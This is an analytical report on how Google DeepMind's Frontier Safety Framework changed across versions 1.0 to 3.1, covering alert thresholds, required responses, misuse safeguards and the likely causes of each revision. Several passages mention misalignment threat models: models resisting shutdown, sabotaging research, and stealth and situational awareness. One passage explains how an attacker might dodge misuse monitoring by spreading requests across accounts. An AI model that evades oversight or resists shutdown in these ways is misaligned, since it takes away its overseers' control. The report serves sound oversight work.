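Google DeepMind usually doesn't publish the score that would trigger an alert, so it could have moved the cyber threshold considerably without outsiders noticing. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, and both reached the threshold. If the threshold was simply a number of hard challenges solved, it was at most 4 in May 2025. The company could have raised it to as high as 11 by November and still reported an alert.

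Google DeepMind's November report is ambiguous about whether the alert threshold had changed. After describing the rise from 6 solved challenges to 11, the company wrote that this "takes Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold", which could mean that 6 had not been enough. But it also wrote that Gemini 3 Pro "continues" to meet a threshold that the Gemini 2.5 models had reached first, which suggests that the threshold had stayed the same. The first phrase may be loose wording. The company had also redefined the critical level in September, so it might have had good reason to recalibrate the alert.

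A reset would be even harder to detect if it prevented an alert. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the alert threshold for machine learning research was an average score of 1.5 and a new model scored 1.6. If the company raised the threshold to 1.8 before publishing, it could truthfully report that the model was below it. Readers who saw the 1.6 score would have no reason to suspect that the threshold had changed.

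Some thresholds may have no number to publish, because version 3.1 allows any of them to rest partly on expert judgement. Version 3.0 had tied them to the early-warning tests, except in machine learning research. Expert judgement makes sense where scores are a poor guide to danger, as they often are for CBRN. But a standard based on judgement can change without anyone deciding to change it, for example if a new panel of experts requires more capability before concluding that a model has reached the threshold.

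A reset would not necessarily become public under the framework's disclosure rules either. In 2024, the company was exploring policies for alerting relevant outside bodies when models reached its evaluation thresholds. In version 3.1, it does not promise to publish alert thresholds or changes to them. Because the new option is part of the response to an individual alert, the company could use it without issuing a new version of the framework.

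The model cards since April contain no record of a reset. Gemini 3.7 Flash set off the cyber alert again in August, so any increase in that threshold by then was too small to prevent another alert. For CBRN, the company would have had difficulty describing the model as far from the critical level, given what some experts had obtained from it. Google DeepMind released the model with updated safeguards in both domains.

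Google DeepMind relied on Gemini 3.7 Flash's results when it assessed Gemini 3.8 Flash. The September card for Gemini 3.8 Flash mentions neither the earlier alerts nor any extra cyber tests like those on Gemini 3.5 and 3.6 Flash. The company may have seen no need for more tests because the full assessment of Gemini 3.7 Flash was only three weeks old. Cards are summaries, so the lack of any recorded threshold change is weak evidence that none took place. A change would be more likely to appear in a full framework report, such as those on Gemini 3.7 and Gemini 4 Argon.

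## Did the response required after an alert become weaker or stronger?

Google DeepMind's framework came to require a weaker response to an alert, while its rules for a model at a critical level mostly became stricter. The change to the alert response has mattered more so far, because models have repeatedly triggered alerts and none up to Gemini 3.7 Flash is on record as reaching a critical level. The company's accounts of what it did after each alert do not show its actual response weakening in the same way. After it removed the last mention of a hold from its rules, it kept some safeguards that the rules did not require, and later strengthened them.

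### From "would" to "may" to silence

In every version of the framework, the company draws up a response plan after an alert. The versions differ on what happens if the alert comes before suitable safeguards are ready.

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind wrote that after an alert it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols, such as a more precise early-warning test. Either way, it could not let a model reach a critical level without suitable security for its weights, or deploy a model at that level without suitable safeguards.

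This commitment required the company to either stop or improve a test once a model reached the alert threshold, before the model was expected to be dangerous. The company could therefore have continued without stopping, as long as it improved the test.

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote only that the response plan "may involve" a hold until it could apply adequate mitigations. A company can always pause its own product, so this described an option it already had. The change from "would" to "may" weakened the wording more than any other change, and it came in February 2025, before either of that year's new alerts.

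Google DeepMind dropped the sentence in version 3.0 and did not restore it in version 3.1. Deleting an option makes little difference in itself. Version 3.0 also added a more important provision, under which the company deems a model's severe risk acceptable for further development and deployment if the model has reached no critical level. Version 2.0 contained no such general clearance.

Both later versions still bar the release of a model at a critical level while the company judges the risk unacceptable. An internal governance body must approve the case for release first. The rules now require a hold on release only at the critical level.

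Suppose a model sets off the CBRN alert, the company is confident that the model is below the critical level, and stronger safeguards need another three months of work.

| Version | What the company has to do in the meantime |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Hold deployment or development, or add protocols such as a more precise test |
| 2.0 | Have governance bodies approve a response plan, which may include a hold |
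| 3.0 | Draw up a response plan, but it may release the model |
| 3.1 | Same as version 3.0, and the plan may include moving the alert threshold if the model is far from the critical level |

The company might still wait three months under version 3.1. It just hasn't said that it would.

The current rules also leave more of the preparation until later. In the glossary of version 3.1, Google DeepMind describes response plans as preparation for "future models" reaching a critical level. It says it may choose specific mitigations only when a model reaches a level, because it can't always anticipate what models beyond the current frontier will need. Waiting is reasonable for the details, which depend on the threats at the time. But a monitoring system takes time to build and test, and the alert is supposed to provide that time.

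The earlier hold could apply to development as well as deployment. For misuse levels, versions 3.0 and 3.1 let development continue without passing the deployment test, but they still make adequate security for the model weights a condition of continuing. Neither version says outright that development would stop if the company couldn't meet that condition.

A less noticeable deletion may have weakened the required response more than removing the sentence about holds did. Version 2.0 required governance bodies such as the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council or the Responsibility and Safety Council to review and approve the response plan after an alert. The company dropped this requirement in version 3.0, after both 2025 alerts were public, and did not restore it in version 3.1. Staff may still seek approval, and version 3.1 refers in general terms to safety reviews and escalation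 procedures.

### Stricter rules at the levels themselves

Most of the tightening applies once a model has reached a critical or tracked level.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases that need review at a misuse critical level | Depends on the grade of safeguards | General availability | All external releases | All external releases |
| Internal use covered | Some, at higher grades of safeguards | Not specifically | Large-scale use, for machine learning research levels | High-risk use, for machine learning research and misalignment levels |
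| Weight security for CBRN and cyber | No grade assigned | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
| Review below the critical level | None | None | None | At tracked levels |

Version 3.0 closed a gap by extending the requirement for a safety case review from general availability to all external releases. Version 2.0 defined general availability as public release for production use, without significant restrictions on who could use the model or how. A preview could fall outside that definition even if it had millions of users. Google first offered Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview. If that preview had been at a critical level, version 3.0 would have required a review of the safety case before people could use it, but version 2.0 would not clearly have done so.

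Version 2.0 required safety cases for more models than version 1.0 did, but made the standard for passing less definite. In version 1.0, the safety case belonged to one of several grades of safeguards, and the company had not yet decided which grade each critical level needed. Version 2.0 extended the process to every misuse level. Under version 1.0's grade, however, the company would have set a limit on the number of incidents in advance and released the model only after showing that its safeguards could meet it. Version 2.0 required only that a governance body find the safety case "adequate".

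The rules after release also became weaker in one way and stronger in another. Under version 2.0, the company "will" update a safety case through further attacks on its safeguards and revised threat models. Since version 3.0, it "may" do so, depending on what its monitoring finds, but it now has to submit any material update to a governance body for review.

Internal use matters most for risks that don't depend on outsiders, such as a model sabotaging research, which can happen without the model ever being released. Version 3.0 required a review before large-scale internal use of a model that had reached a machine learning research level. Version 3.1 replaced "large scale" with "high-risk", which covers uses such as building internal security infrastructure or automating AI research. The rule now covers a small team that lets a model rewrite security software, but probably not thousands of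 employees who use it to draft emails. This seems a better criterion, though the company decides which uses are high-risk.

The company requires no such review of internal use for the misuse levels. In version 3.1, it judged that existing controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, were enough to deal with employees who might misuse a model.

In version 3.1, the company raised its security recommendation for CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation to level 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's level 2. The added measures include staff dedicated to insider threats, checks for tampering with training data, exercises that simulate advanced hacking groups, and round-the-clock incident response. The recommendations for machine learning research stayed at levels 3 and 4, which now build on 2+.

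These levels are harder to compare with version 1.0, which did not assign its security grades to particular critical levels and so set no requirement that version 2.0 could reduce. Version 2.0's level 2 does look lower than version 1.0's mildest grade above normal industry practice, which corresponded roughly to level 3 in an earlier RAND working paper. Google DeepMind (2025) listed the security recommendations among the main updates when it announced version 2.0.

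A GovAI member wrote in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the company "commits to a higher security standard". This slightly overstates the commitment, because level 2+ is a recommendation and the company may accept other protection it considers adequate. The measures listed for that level are also only examples of what it may include.

The framework now requires some formal review of models that reach a tracked level but remain below the critical levels. An alert doesn't trigger this review. Gemini 3.7 Flash set off two alerts but didn't reach a tracked level, so the new requirement didn't apply to it.

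Google DeepMind also removed a broad escape clause. In version 2.0, it wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether other developers adopted similar ones. Since version 3.0, it has left out that condition and said instead that the measures will protect society effectively only if the whole industry applies them.

### Small releases and other companies' models

Version 3.1 lets the company skip the full capability assessment for low-risk external deployments, such as giving a model to a small number of trusted testers. A governance body must first find that the limits on access would make the release acceptable even if the model had reached a tracked or critical level.

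The exception for small releases can be sensible. If ten vetted researchers use a model under close supervision, its exact score on a biology test may make little difference to the risk. The exception is looser than version 3.0, which required a risk assessment for a new frontier model's first external release, even a small one. But it is stricter than version 2.0, which required no review of the safety case for small releases.

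The exception depends on how well the company limits access. Trusted testers can leak what they learn, and the definition of a low-risk release sets no maximum number of users. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), a report on a biosecurity effort by the company, mentions restricted releases that count as "low-risk" under the framework.

Other provisions let the company take its competitors' models into account. When it decides whether safeguards are good enough for a model at a misuse level, it may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and less well protected. The company reasons that if they are, its own release probably adds little risk.

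In a hypothetical example, the yearly chance of a severe attack would be 1 percent without generative AI. A competitor's poorly protected model has raised it to 3 percent, and an equally capable Gemini model would raise it to 3.2 percent. The Gemini model might reach the critical level, because Google DeepMind defines that level relative to a world without generative AI. But the company could judge the release relative to the current market, where the model would add only 0.2 percentage points of risk.

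This reasoning makes sense for a single decision, because strict safeguards on one model prevent little harm if attackers can easily use another. But two companies could each cite the other's weak safeguards as a reason not to improve their own. If the competitor later strengthened its safeguards, Gemini would become the easier model to misuse, and version 3.1 does not expressly require Google DeepMind to reconsider its decision in that case.

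Version 2.0 allowed the company to adjust its recommended security if a model was no more capable than other widely available models, but did not list this comparison among the factors in a safety case. Its example was models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In version 3.0, the company replaced that example with models that have weaker security. This made the rule looser, because the comparison can now count even if the other models have demonstrably contributed to severe risks. The company also added that security may be adequate if it matches or exceeds that of similar models.

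For machine learning research and misalignment, Google DeepMind may compare its weight security with that of other models, but the listed factors for deployment do not include competitors' safeguards. It also did not cite competitors' safeguards when it explained why Deep Think's were sufficient.

### What the company did after each alert

| Model | Finding | Response the company described |
|---|---|---|
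| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyber alert | Mitigations and more frequent testing |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | CBRN alert, with the critical level not ruled out at launch; cyber alert | CBRN safety case reviewed before launch, blocking, monitoring, account enforcement and level 2 security; cyber measures continued |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Cyber alert, no CBRN alert | Mitigations in both domains |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cyber alert, no CBRN alert | Cyber mitigations continued |
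| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Cyber and CBRN alerts | Updated safeguards in both domains |

The response to Gemini 2.5 Pro is the hardest to assess. By August 2025, Google DeepMind was testing "at a higher frequency" and had deployed cyber mitigations, which it reported but did not describe in the Deep Think card. It had published cyber results for the March and May versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the card also covers a June version and Deep Think itself. That is consistent with frequent testing, but the company did not say how often it had tested before, so outsiders can't confirm that the frequency rose.

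By May, people had been using the model for weeks, and the company was still putting its response plan in place. Even version 1.0 might not have required a hold, because more frequent testing could have counted as an additional protocol. The weaker wording of version 2.0 may therefore not have changed the first cyber response.

Deep Think received the most thoroughly documented response of 2025. Google DeepMind presented the safety case and the council's review as steps the framework required. But version 2.0 expressly required them only for a model that had reached a critical level, and the company hadn't decided whether Deep Think had reached one. In this case, the company applied its rules more strictly than they were written.

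Some of the company's safeguards for Deep Think blocked dangerous answers immediately, and limits on how much each person could use the model slowed attempts to extract information. Monitoring ran afterwards, so it could not stop the first harmful answer, but the delay allowed slower and more powerful analysis that could uncover a longer project.

To use invented numbers, if the monitoring had a 5 percent chance of flagging each dangerous exchange, independently of the others, an attacker who needed 60 exchanges would have about a 95 percent chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). This is why the company could take some reassurance from the length of a weapons project. But if the attacker spread the exchanges over ten accounts, a single flag might expose only a tenth of the project. Detection also doesn't automatically lead to a ban. The company said that egregious cases confirmed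 by human reviewers were subject to "potential account enforcement".

The alert led to new safeguards on Deep Think's use but to no disclosed security upgrade, because the model's weights already had level 2 protection.

With Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind did more than its framework required by keeping CBRN mitigations even though there was no CBRN alert. It also continued its cyber mitigations, which it judged to "substantially reduce the risk posed".

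The company made that judgement itself. Outside groups had tested an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, mainly for what it could do and how it tended to behave. The company described their results as a baseline for seeing how safety would improve as it added further mitigations, so the results are weak evidence of how well the final safeguards worked.

In February 2026, Google DeepMind reported that cyber mitigations remained active for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It strengthened the CBRN safeguards for Gemini 3.6 Flash in July, before the next CBRN alert, and updated them again for Gemini 3.7 Flash in August. On this evidence, the company's practice became somewhat stricter after 2025, although the rules for responding to an alert had become looser. The improvement is clearer for CBRN than for cyber, where the company mostly reported continuing existing measures.

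Nearly all of this evidence comes from Google DeepMind. Users can see whether a model refuses a dangerous request, and outside researchers can try to get around its safeguards. But neither group can see how well the monitoring works, who has access to the weights or whether a governance body rejected an earlier safety case. The company did not publish the Deep Think safety case. Its own teams tested the safeguards, but it gave no figures for how often those tests defeated them.

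Google DeepMind has made a plainer promise in public than in its framework. In July 2026, Helen King, its vice president of responsibility, told Axios that if a model were reaching a critical level without appropriate mitigations, "we would not be launching". She added that no model had reached such a level. Her statement is close in tone to version 1.0, but it covers only launches, not development, and does not mention alerts.

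Google added controls on who could use Gemini 4 Argon. It published its safety post, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), 13 days after the restricted launch. The low-risk exception could have applied to that first stage of the release, but the order of events does not show that Google used it.

The October report on Argon also covers safeguards more systematically than the Deep Think card did. Google DeepMind devoted about eight pages to misuse safeguards and separately evaluated their coverage and their resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round them. It also found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", which suggests that Argon was below the critical level for accelerating AI research.

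For CBRN, cyber and misalignment, the safeguards alone can't show whether Argon reached a tracked or critical level, because the company also applies such safeguards to models below those levels. If Gemini 4 Carbon had reached such a level, version 3.1 would have required a governance body to accept the remaining risk before the model's wider release in November.

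## Did the findings prompt the revisions?

The 2025 alerts almost certainly did not influence version 2.0 of the framework. They probably influenced parts of version 3.0, and they are the best explanation for one provision in version 3.1, the option to move an alert threshold. But nothing in the framework documents or their announcements shows that Google DeepMind made a revision because of an alert. Earlier plans, an EU code of practice and a Californian law explain many of the other changes.

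The order of events is only weak evidence that the findings prompted the revisions. Every full assessment from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.7 Flash reported a cyber alert, so any revision after May 2025 would have followed an alert, whatever its cause.

An alert could have prompted a revision that Google DeepMind would not otherwise have made, brought forward one it had already planned, or changed what the new version contained. The evidence is strongest for the third possibility.

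### What evidence exists

The announcement of version 3.0 lacks the most direct evidence, a statement that the alerts led to the changes. In it, Flynn and colleagues credited work with outside experts, "evolving best practices" and "lessons learned from implementing previous versions", without mentioning Gemini 2.5. Those lessons probably included the alerts, because the company applied the framework to the Gemini 2.5 models between versions 2.0 and 3.0, and the two alerts were the most important results.

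In its November report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind further explained that it had changed the framework to assess risks more accurately "in proportion to severity", judging them more by expected harm than by capability alone, and to address them before models reached critical levels. This explains what the company wanted from the change, but not what convinced it that the old method was inaccurate. Deep Think's unsettled status at launch is an obvious possible reason. The report summarizes the 2025 alerts directly after this explanation, but the company did not connect the two.

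The company's explanation predates Gemini 3 Pro's results, so the company did not invent it to fit them. Flynn and colleagues wrote in September that the framework addresses risks "in proportion to their severity", and version 3.0 already contained the expected-harm definitions.

On the day version 3.0 came out, Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* presented it as a response to new threats from models that resist being turned off or are too persuasive. Those threats explain the additions to the framework, but not why Google DeepMind rewrote the cyber and CBRN levels.

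Changes concentrated in the domains with alerts would also suggest a link. The September changes partly fit that pattern, but the company applied the same expected-harm standard to manipulation, where it had reported no alert. The April changes do not fit the pattern.

Dated drafts would be better evidence if they showed that staff wrote the new definitions after seeing the test results, but Google DeepMind has not published any with the framework. The footnotes of version 3.0 cite two of the company's research papers, from April and May 2025, so staff were still working on parts of the text after Gemini 2.5 Pro's release. Those footnotes concern safeguards and safety cases, however, so they don't show when staff wrote the new critical levels.

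### Version 2.0

In *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which announced version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that the revision resulted from working with outside experts and using the framework to evaluate models such as Gemini 2.0. But Gemini 2.0 came before the models that set off the 2025 alerts.

The summit calendar may explain when version 2.0 came out. Version 1.0 was released four days before the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and version 2.0 six days before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, says that sixteen companies agreed in Seoul to publish such frameworks. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit. Google DeepMind already had one, so it didn't need a second version to keep the promise, but the summit was a natural occasion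 to release it. The timing of the two releases could also be a coincidence.

Better threat modelling probably explains much of the content of the revisions. In version 2.0, the company wrote that it had updated its critical levels and the threat models behind them. It also removed a whole risk domain, autonomy, reasoning that the new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk and that its threat models did not call for heightened deployment safeguards against misuse. The company was therefore dropping critical levels before it had reported any alert, which makes its removal of the cyber autonomy level in version 3.0 look less unusual.

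### Version 3.0

Google DeepMind had planned many of the September changes in February. In a list of future work in version 2.0, it wrote that there was "significant room for improvement" in its understanding of the risks and in its set of critical levels. It also expected to add new risk domains and take a broader approach to the risks of automated AI research. It acted on each of these points in version 3.0.

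The third version could therefore have appeared without the alerts. The alerts could still explain some of its contents, because the February plan did not mention expected harm. The plan also raised the possibility of adding higher critical levels in existing domains, but the company rewrote the levels it already had.

Advances in threat modelling explain the manipulation level well. Google DeepMind traces its approach to 2024 research by El-Sayed and colleagues, who distinguished the harm of bypassing a person's reasoning from the harm that results, such as financial loss or damage to democracy. The framework covers only the resulting harm. The research was more than a year old when version 3.0 came out and predates both alerts.

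The same explanation is weaker for cyber. The company's tests draw on a March 2025 paper by Rodriguez and colleagues. The paper's analysis of past attacks supports a definition based on costs, which the company dropped in September. In November, the company still said its cyber tests aimed to estimate how much a model would reduce attackers' costs on average. For CBRN, the company did not say when it made its rough estimates of harm. If it made them before the alerts, they would be a strong rival explanation for the new definition.

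### The European code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice accounts for a different part of version 3.0. The Code, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models. Google announced later that month that it would sign. The duties began to apply to new models on 2 August, 51 days before version 3.0. Gemini 3 Pro would be the company's first new-generation model released under them.

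The wording of version 3.0 has several traces of European law:

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | European parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities covered | "Powerful capabilities" | "High-impact capabilities" | The AI Act uses the same phrase to define systemic risk |
| Aim of framework reviews | Better understanding of risks and benefits | Management of "systemic risk" | The Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models |
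| Watching for problems after release | Review of misuse incidents and further tests | "Post-market monitoring" | A standard term in EU product law, also used in the Code |
| Timing of reviews | "Periodically" | An update at least once a year | The Code calls for regular assessments of the framework |

The framework's structure also matches the Code's. METR (2025) drew mainly on the Code's chapter on safety and security for its template for company frameworks. The template's risk assessment process starts with identification and analysis and ends with a decision about whether the risk is acceptable, the same sequence Google DeepMind set out in version 3.0. The template also includes assessments of the framework at least once a year, as the company does. The phrase "systemic risk" appears again in the Gemini 3 Pro report, where the company considered whether outside tests had exposed deficiencies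 in its "systemic risk assessment and mitigation processes".

Any one of these phrases could have come from general industry usage, but together they make it very likely that Google DeepMind had the Code in mind when it wrote version 3.0.

But the Code is a much weaker explanation for the new critical levels. The passage METR quotes requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities. Signatories may also use risk estimates, so a definition based on expected harm is allowed but not required. By dropping the tenfold cost reduction and the example of doubled AI progress, the company made its levels harder to measure, contrary to the Code's requirement.

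However, the Code may have made the alerts more important, because it requires companies to define at least one risk tier that the model has not reached. Google DeepMind had only one CBRN level, and in August 2025 it could not rule out that Deep Think had reached it. If a later model had clearly reached that level, the company would have needed to define a higher one. The Code therefore gave staff a legal reason to think about where the level belonged, alongside the practical reason the alert gave them.

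The Deep Think alert may also have led to more detailed rules on safeguards. In version 2.0, the company named only the likelihood and consequences of misuse as factors in a safety case. In version 3.0, it listed five groups of factors, including how well safeguards resist attempts to bypass them, what happens if they fail and how widely the company will release the model. The company had prepared Deep Think's safety case about seven weeks earlier, and doing so may have shown it what the existing instructions left out.

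A regular schedule can't explain version 3.0, because the promise of a yearly update first appeared in that version. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, is also a poor explanation, because Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a week after version 3.0 came out. DeepMind staff could have read the bill while it was before the legislature, but version 3.0 shows clearer signs of European influence.

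### Version 3.1

SB 53 is a much better candidate for version 3.1. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Several of the April changes correspond to what the law says a framework must describe, and one corresponds to the European Code:

| Change in version 3.1 | Legal parallel |
|---|---|
| Tracked levels below the critical ones | SB 53 allows "multiple-tiered thresholds" |
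| Protection of model weights from "unauthorized modification" as well as theft | SB 53 covers both |
| Extra security against insiders and non-state groups | The Code covers both groups |
| Use of information about incidents after release | SB 53 covers the response to serious safety incidents |
| Section on internal governance | SB 53 covers governance practices that put the framework into effect |
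| Yearly "update" becomes a yearly "review" | SB 53 requires a yearly review, with updates as appropriate |

Rijo describes three of the six changes in the company's log as editorial: the fuller account of risk management, the governance section and the glossary. The first two may be more than editorial, since they are among the changes that legal duties explain best. The governance section is vague, as one might expect if its main purpose was to cover a required topic.

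Version 3.1 also adds a link, in a footnote, to a page about how Anthropic, a rival developer, complies with SB 53. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the commentary by a GovAI member, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate documents for their legal obligations, but Google DeepMind does not appear to have. If the framework also has to serve as a legal compliance document, legal requirements will affect its wording. The commentary also suggests that the new five-step process makes it easier to see how Google meets some of its obligations.

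The law doesn't fully explain the revision. It lets developers use several tiers of thresholds but doesn't require them to. Version 3.1 also came out 106 days after the law took effect, and if the company had considered the revision necessary for compliance, it should have published it by New Year. In April the company replaced the phrase "systemic risk" with "significant and severe risk". That change would be strange if European compliance had been the main aim, though it suits a framework with two tiers.

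The yearly schedule explains even less. Under version 3.0, the next update was due by 22 September 2026, and version 3.1 came 158 days early. Google DeepMind had promised to act sooner if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to it, had been "materially undermined". It did not say in April that this had happened. An informal habit of revising the framework every seven to nine months would fit the dates better, but it would not explain the contents of the revisions.

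Google's brief explanation for the new tracked levels does not mention any test result. In a note added to the September announcement, the company wrote that the levels would help it "spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner". The note may be part of the justification that SB 53 requires developers to publish when they materially change a framework.

The new option lets the company move an alert threshold when a model reaches it but remains far from the critical level. Neither law requires this option. By April 2026, four Gemini models had reached the cyber alert threshold over 11 months, and the company had placed all of them below the critical level, which is close to the situation the option covers. Of the changes in the three revisions, this is the one that alerts are most likely to have prompted.

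Deep Think may have influenced another change to the alert rules. The company revised them to let thresholds rest partly on expert judgement, which it had already relied on when it declared that model's CBRN alert.

It is harder to tell whether the findings prompted the new tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. Gemini 3.1 Pro had made large gains in situational awareness two months earlier, but the level's definition is almost word for word the same as in February 2025. The model's results might have affected the decision to attach release conditions to the level. However, the company's researchers had already published their detailed argument about these abilities in May 2025, so the company had reasons to act without the new results.

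### How likely each explanation is

| Explanation | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alerts | Very unlikely | Likely for some definitions and safeguards | Likely for the alert rules |
| Regular schedule or events | Possible, because of the Paris summit | Unlikely | Possible, but not because of the yearly deadline |
| EU Code | Unlikely | Very likely for procedures, unlikely for critical levels | Likely for security |
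| SB 53 | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Very likely for governance and procedures |
| Threat modelling | Very likely | Very likely for manipulation, possible for cyber and CBRN | Possible |

These explanations can all be true of the same version. For version 3.0, a reasonable estimate is a 70 to 80 percent chance that the alerts had some influence on the new cyber or CBRN definitions. There is perhaps only a 30 percent chance that the company would have kept the old definitions without the alerts, because it had planned to refine its levels and adopted the expected-harm standard for manipulation too.

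Dated drafts would be the best evidence of whether the findings prompted the revisions. If the expected-harm definitions were already in a draft before staff saw the Gemini 2.5 results, the alerts can't have prompted them. If the definitions first appeared afterwards, comments on the drafts might show why. The company credits Lewis Ho, Celine Smith, Claudia van der Salm, Joslyn Barnhart and Rohin Shah with developing version 2.0, and they might know when work on its successor began.

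The minutes of the governance bodies that had to approve response plans under version 2.0 would also help, because they should show whether anyone proposed changing a critical level after an alert. Version 3.1 should have a formal assessment behind it, because the company promised in version 3.0 to assess the framework as part of any update, and it listed evaluation results among the possible sources. A compliance checklist matching each clause to the Code or SB 53 would show which changes the lawyers had asked for.

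The most revealing record would be any analysis of whether Deep Think or Gemini 2.5 Pro would have reached the alert thresholds under the proposed definitions. If staff made that comparison before adopting version 3.0, they knew how the change would affect the alerts, and their discussion of the result would show how much it mattered to them.

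## How can an outsider tell a justified revision from a convenient one?

Outsiders can't see why Google DeepMind changed its rules, but they can check whether the company had the chance to tailor a change to a model, and whether it published enough for readers to tell if it did. Version 3.1 of the framework does better on both counts than version 3.0, mainly because more of its changes made the rules stricter. The company published neither numerical alert thresholds nor an independent review with either version.

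An outsider can't judge a revision by the number of alerts, because a justified revision and a convenient one can look alike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company tests 1,000 models and 20 of them are close to a dangerous level.

| Rule | Alerts on the 20 close models | Alerts on the other 980 | All alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test and threshold | 18 | 294 | 312 |
| More accurate test | 18 | 49 | 67 |
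| Original test, higher threshold | 11 | 49 | 60 |

Both changes cut the number of alerts by about four-fifths. The more accurate test still misses only 2 of the 20 close models, while the higher threshold misses 9. Someone who knows only that alerts have become rarer can't tell which change the company made.

### The case for revising

Google DeepMind set its first thresholds in 2024 with little evidence about how a model's abilities turn into real harm, and it has warned in every version that its approach could change. In version 3.1, it still calls the research behind the framework "early and evolving".

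The company had also described its version 2.0 levels as conservative. If it deliberately set them cautiously, better evidence should lead it to loosen more of them than it tightens, so a few looser definitions in a row need not be a sign of bad faith. But this reasoning could excuse any loosening unless the company shows the evidence. It has not published the analysis that put Gemini 2.5 Deep Think below the CBRN critical level.

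Keeping a poor threshold also has drawbacks. Staff may spend months on safeguards against a minor danger while a larger one falls outside the definition. The old CBRN level, for example, did not cover help to moderately funded groups.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, accept part of this case in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They write that some changes may mean a company has learned that its original commitments were badly calibrated. They also distinguish two uses of a safety framework. A company can use one to develop its own methods, which requires flexibility, or outsiders can use it to hold the company to account, which requires specific promises. They think current frameworks are better suited to developing methods. However, lawmakers in California and the EU now rely on them to hold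 companies to account.

A general warning that the rules may change is also a weak defence of any particular change. The warning means the company broke no promise by revising the framework, but it gives readers no reason to think the new rule is better.

### The case against

Google DeepMind writes its own safety framework, decides whether its models comply and can revise the framework, while Google profits from releasing the models. Stelling and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries separate the people who assess risks from those who make decisions, so that commercial pressure is less likely to override safety. They found little sign of this separation in most AI companies' frameworks.

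Vague definitions make the conflict of interest worse, because the company may not need to rewrite a rule to clear a model. If experts estimated that a model would cause anywhere from 10 to 1,000 extra deaths a year, and nobody had said how many would count as severe, the company could defend either answer on whether the model had reached the critical level.

Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, collected similar complaints about the first company frameworks, including Google DeepMind's. Researchers had objected that the capability levels were loosely defined, that outsiders couldn't verify them and that the companies had no clear procedure for updating them. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, proposed that standards bodies define a common list of early warning abilities for all companies. A company being tested would then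 no longer define its capability levels entirely by itself. Pistillo also cites the UK government's advice that thresholds should be testable enough that observers with the same information "would agree on whether a given threshold had been met".

Version 3.0 falls short of that advice. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared company frameworks with the EU's Code of Practice and classed version 3.0's misuse thresholds as qualitative. The institute also noted that Google DeepMind attributes its critical levels to "ongoing analysis" without giving details.

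One reply is that a precise number can fail to measure the danger. In the institute's comparison, xAI, another developer, had set a limit of fewer than 1 answer in 20 to restricted questions about biology and chemistry, but had not connected that figure to any particular threat or safeguard. A verbal definition that describes the harm may be more useful than such a number.

Stelling and colleagues mention another possible remedy, letting outside auditors check what a company does even if its public promises are loose. This could work well for CBRN, where some of the evidence is too dangerous to publish. But Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind only 10 percent for external audit, because it mentioned possible help from outside experts but did not commit to an independent audit.

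### What outside assessments found

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored governance, another scored the rest, and two more checked the results for consistency. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

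| Area | Google DeepMind | Median | Highest company score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 22% | 16% | 32% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 27% | 21% | 41% |
| Governance | 12% | 20% | 49% |
| Overall | 20% | 18% | 34% |

Google DeepMind came fifth overall and did relatively well on the range of risks it covers, but it came third from last on governance. SaferAI was not a complete outsider to the comparison, because it had helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third.

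These percentages measure the wording of a document against a demanding ideal. A framework that combined the best provisions of all twelve companies would score only 54 percent. The researchers did not assess whether the promised processes were good or whether the companies followed them. Google DeepMind, for example, responded to the Deep Think alert more strictly than its written rules required.

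Because Google DeepMind issued version 3.0 during the study, the researchers could also see how the revision changed its scores. They marked it down for less precise critical levels, looser rules on updating safety cases, permission to weigh a model's risk against that of competitors' models, and replacing three named councils with an unnamed "governance function". They didn't object to revision itself, but said that without a list of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a revision that reflects learning from one that weakens the framework. They contrasted this with Anthropic, which in 2026 dropped its promise to pause unilaterally but published a long explanation.

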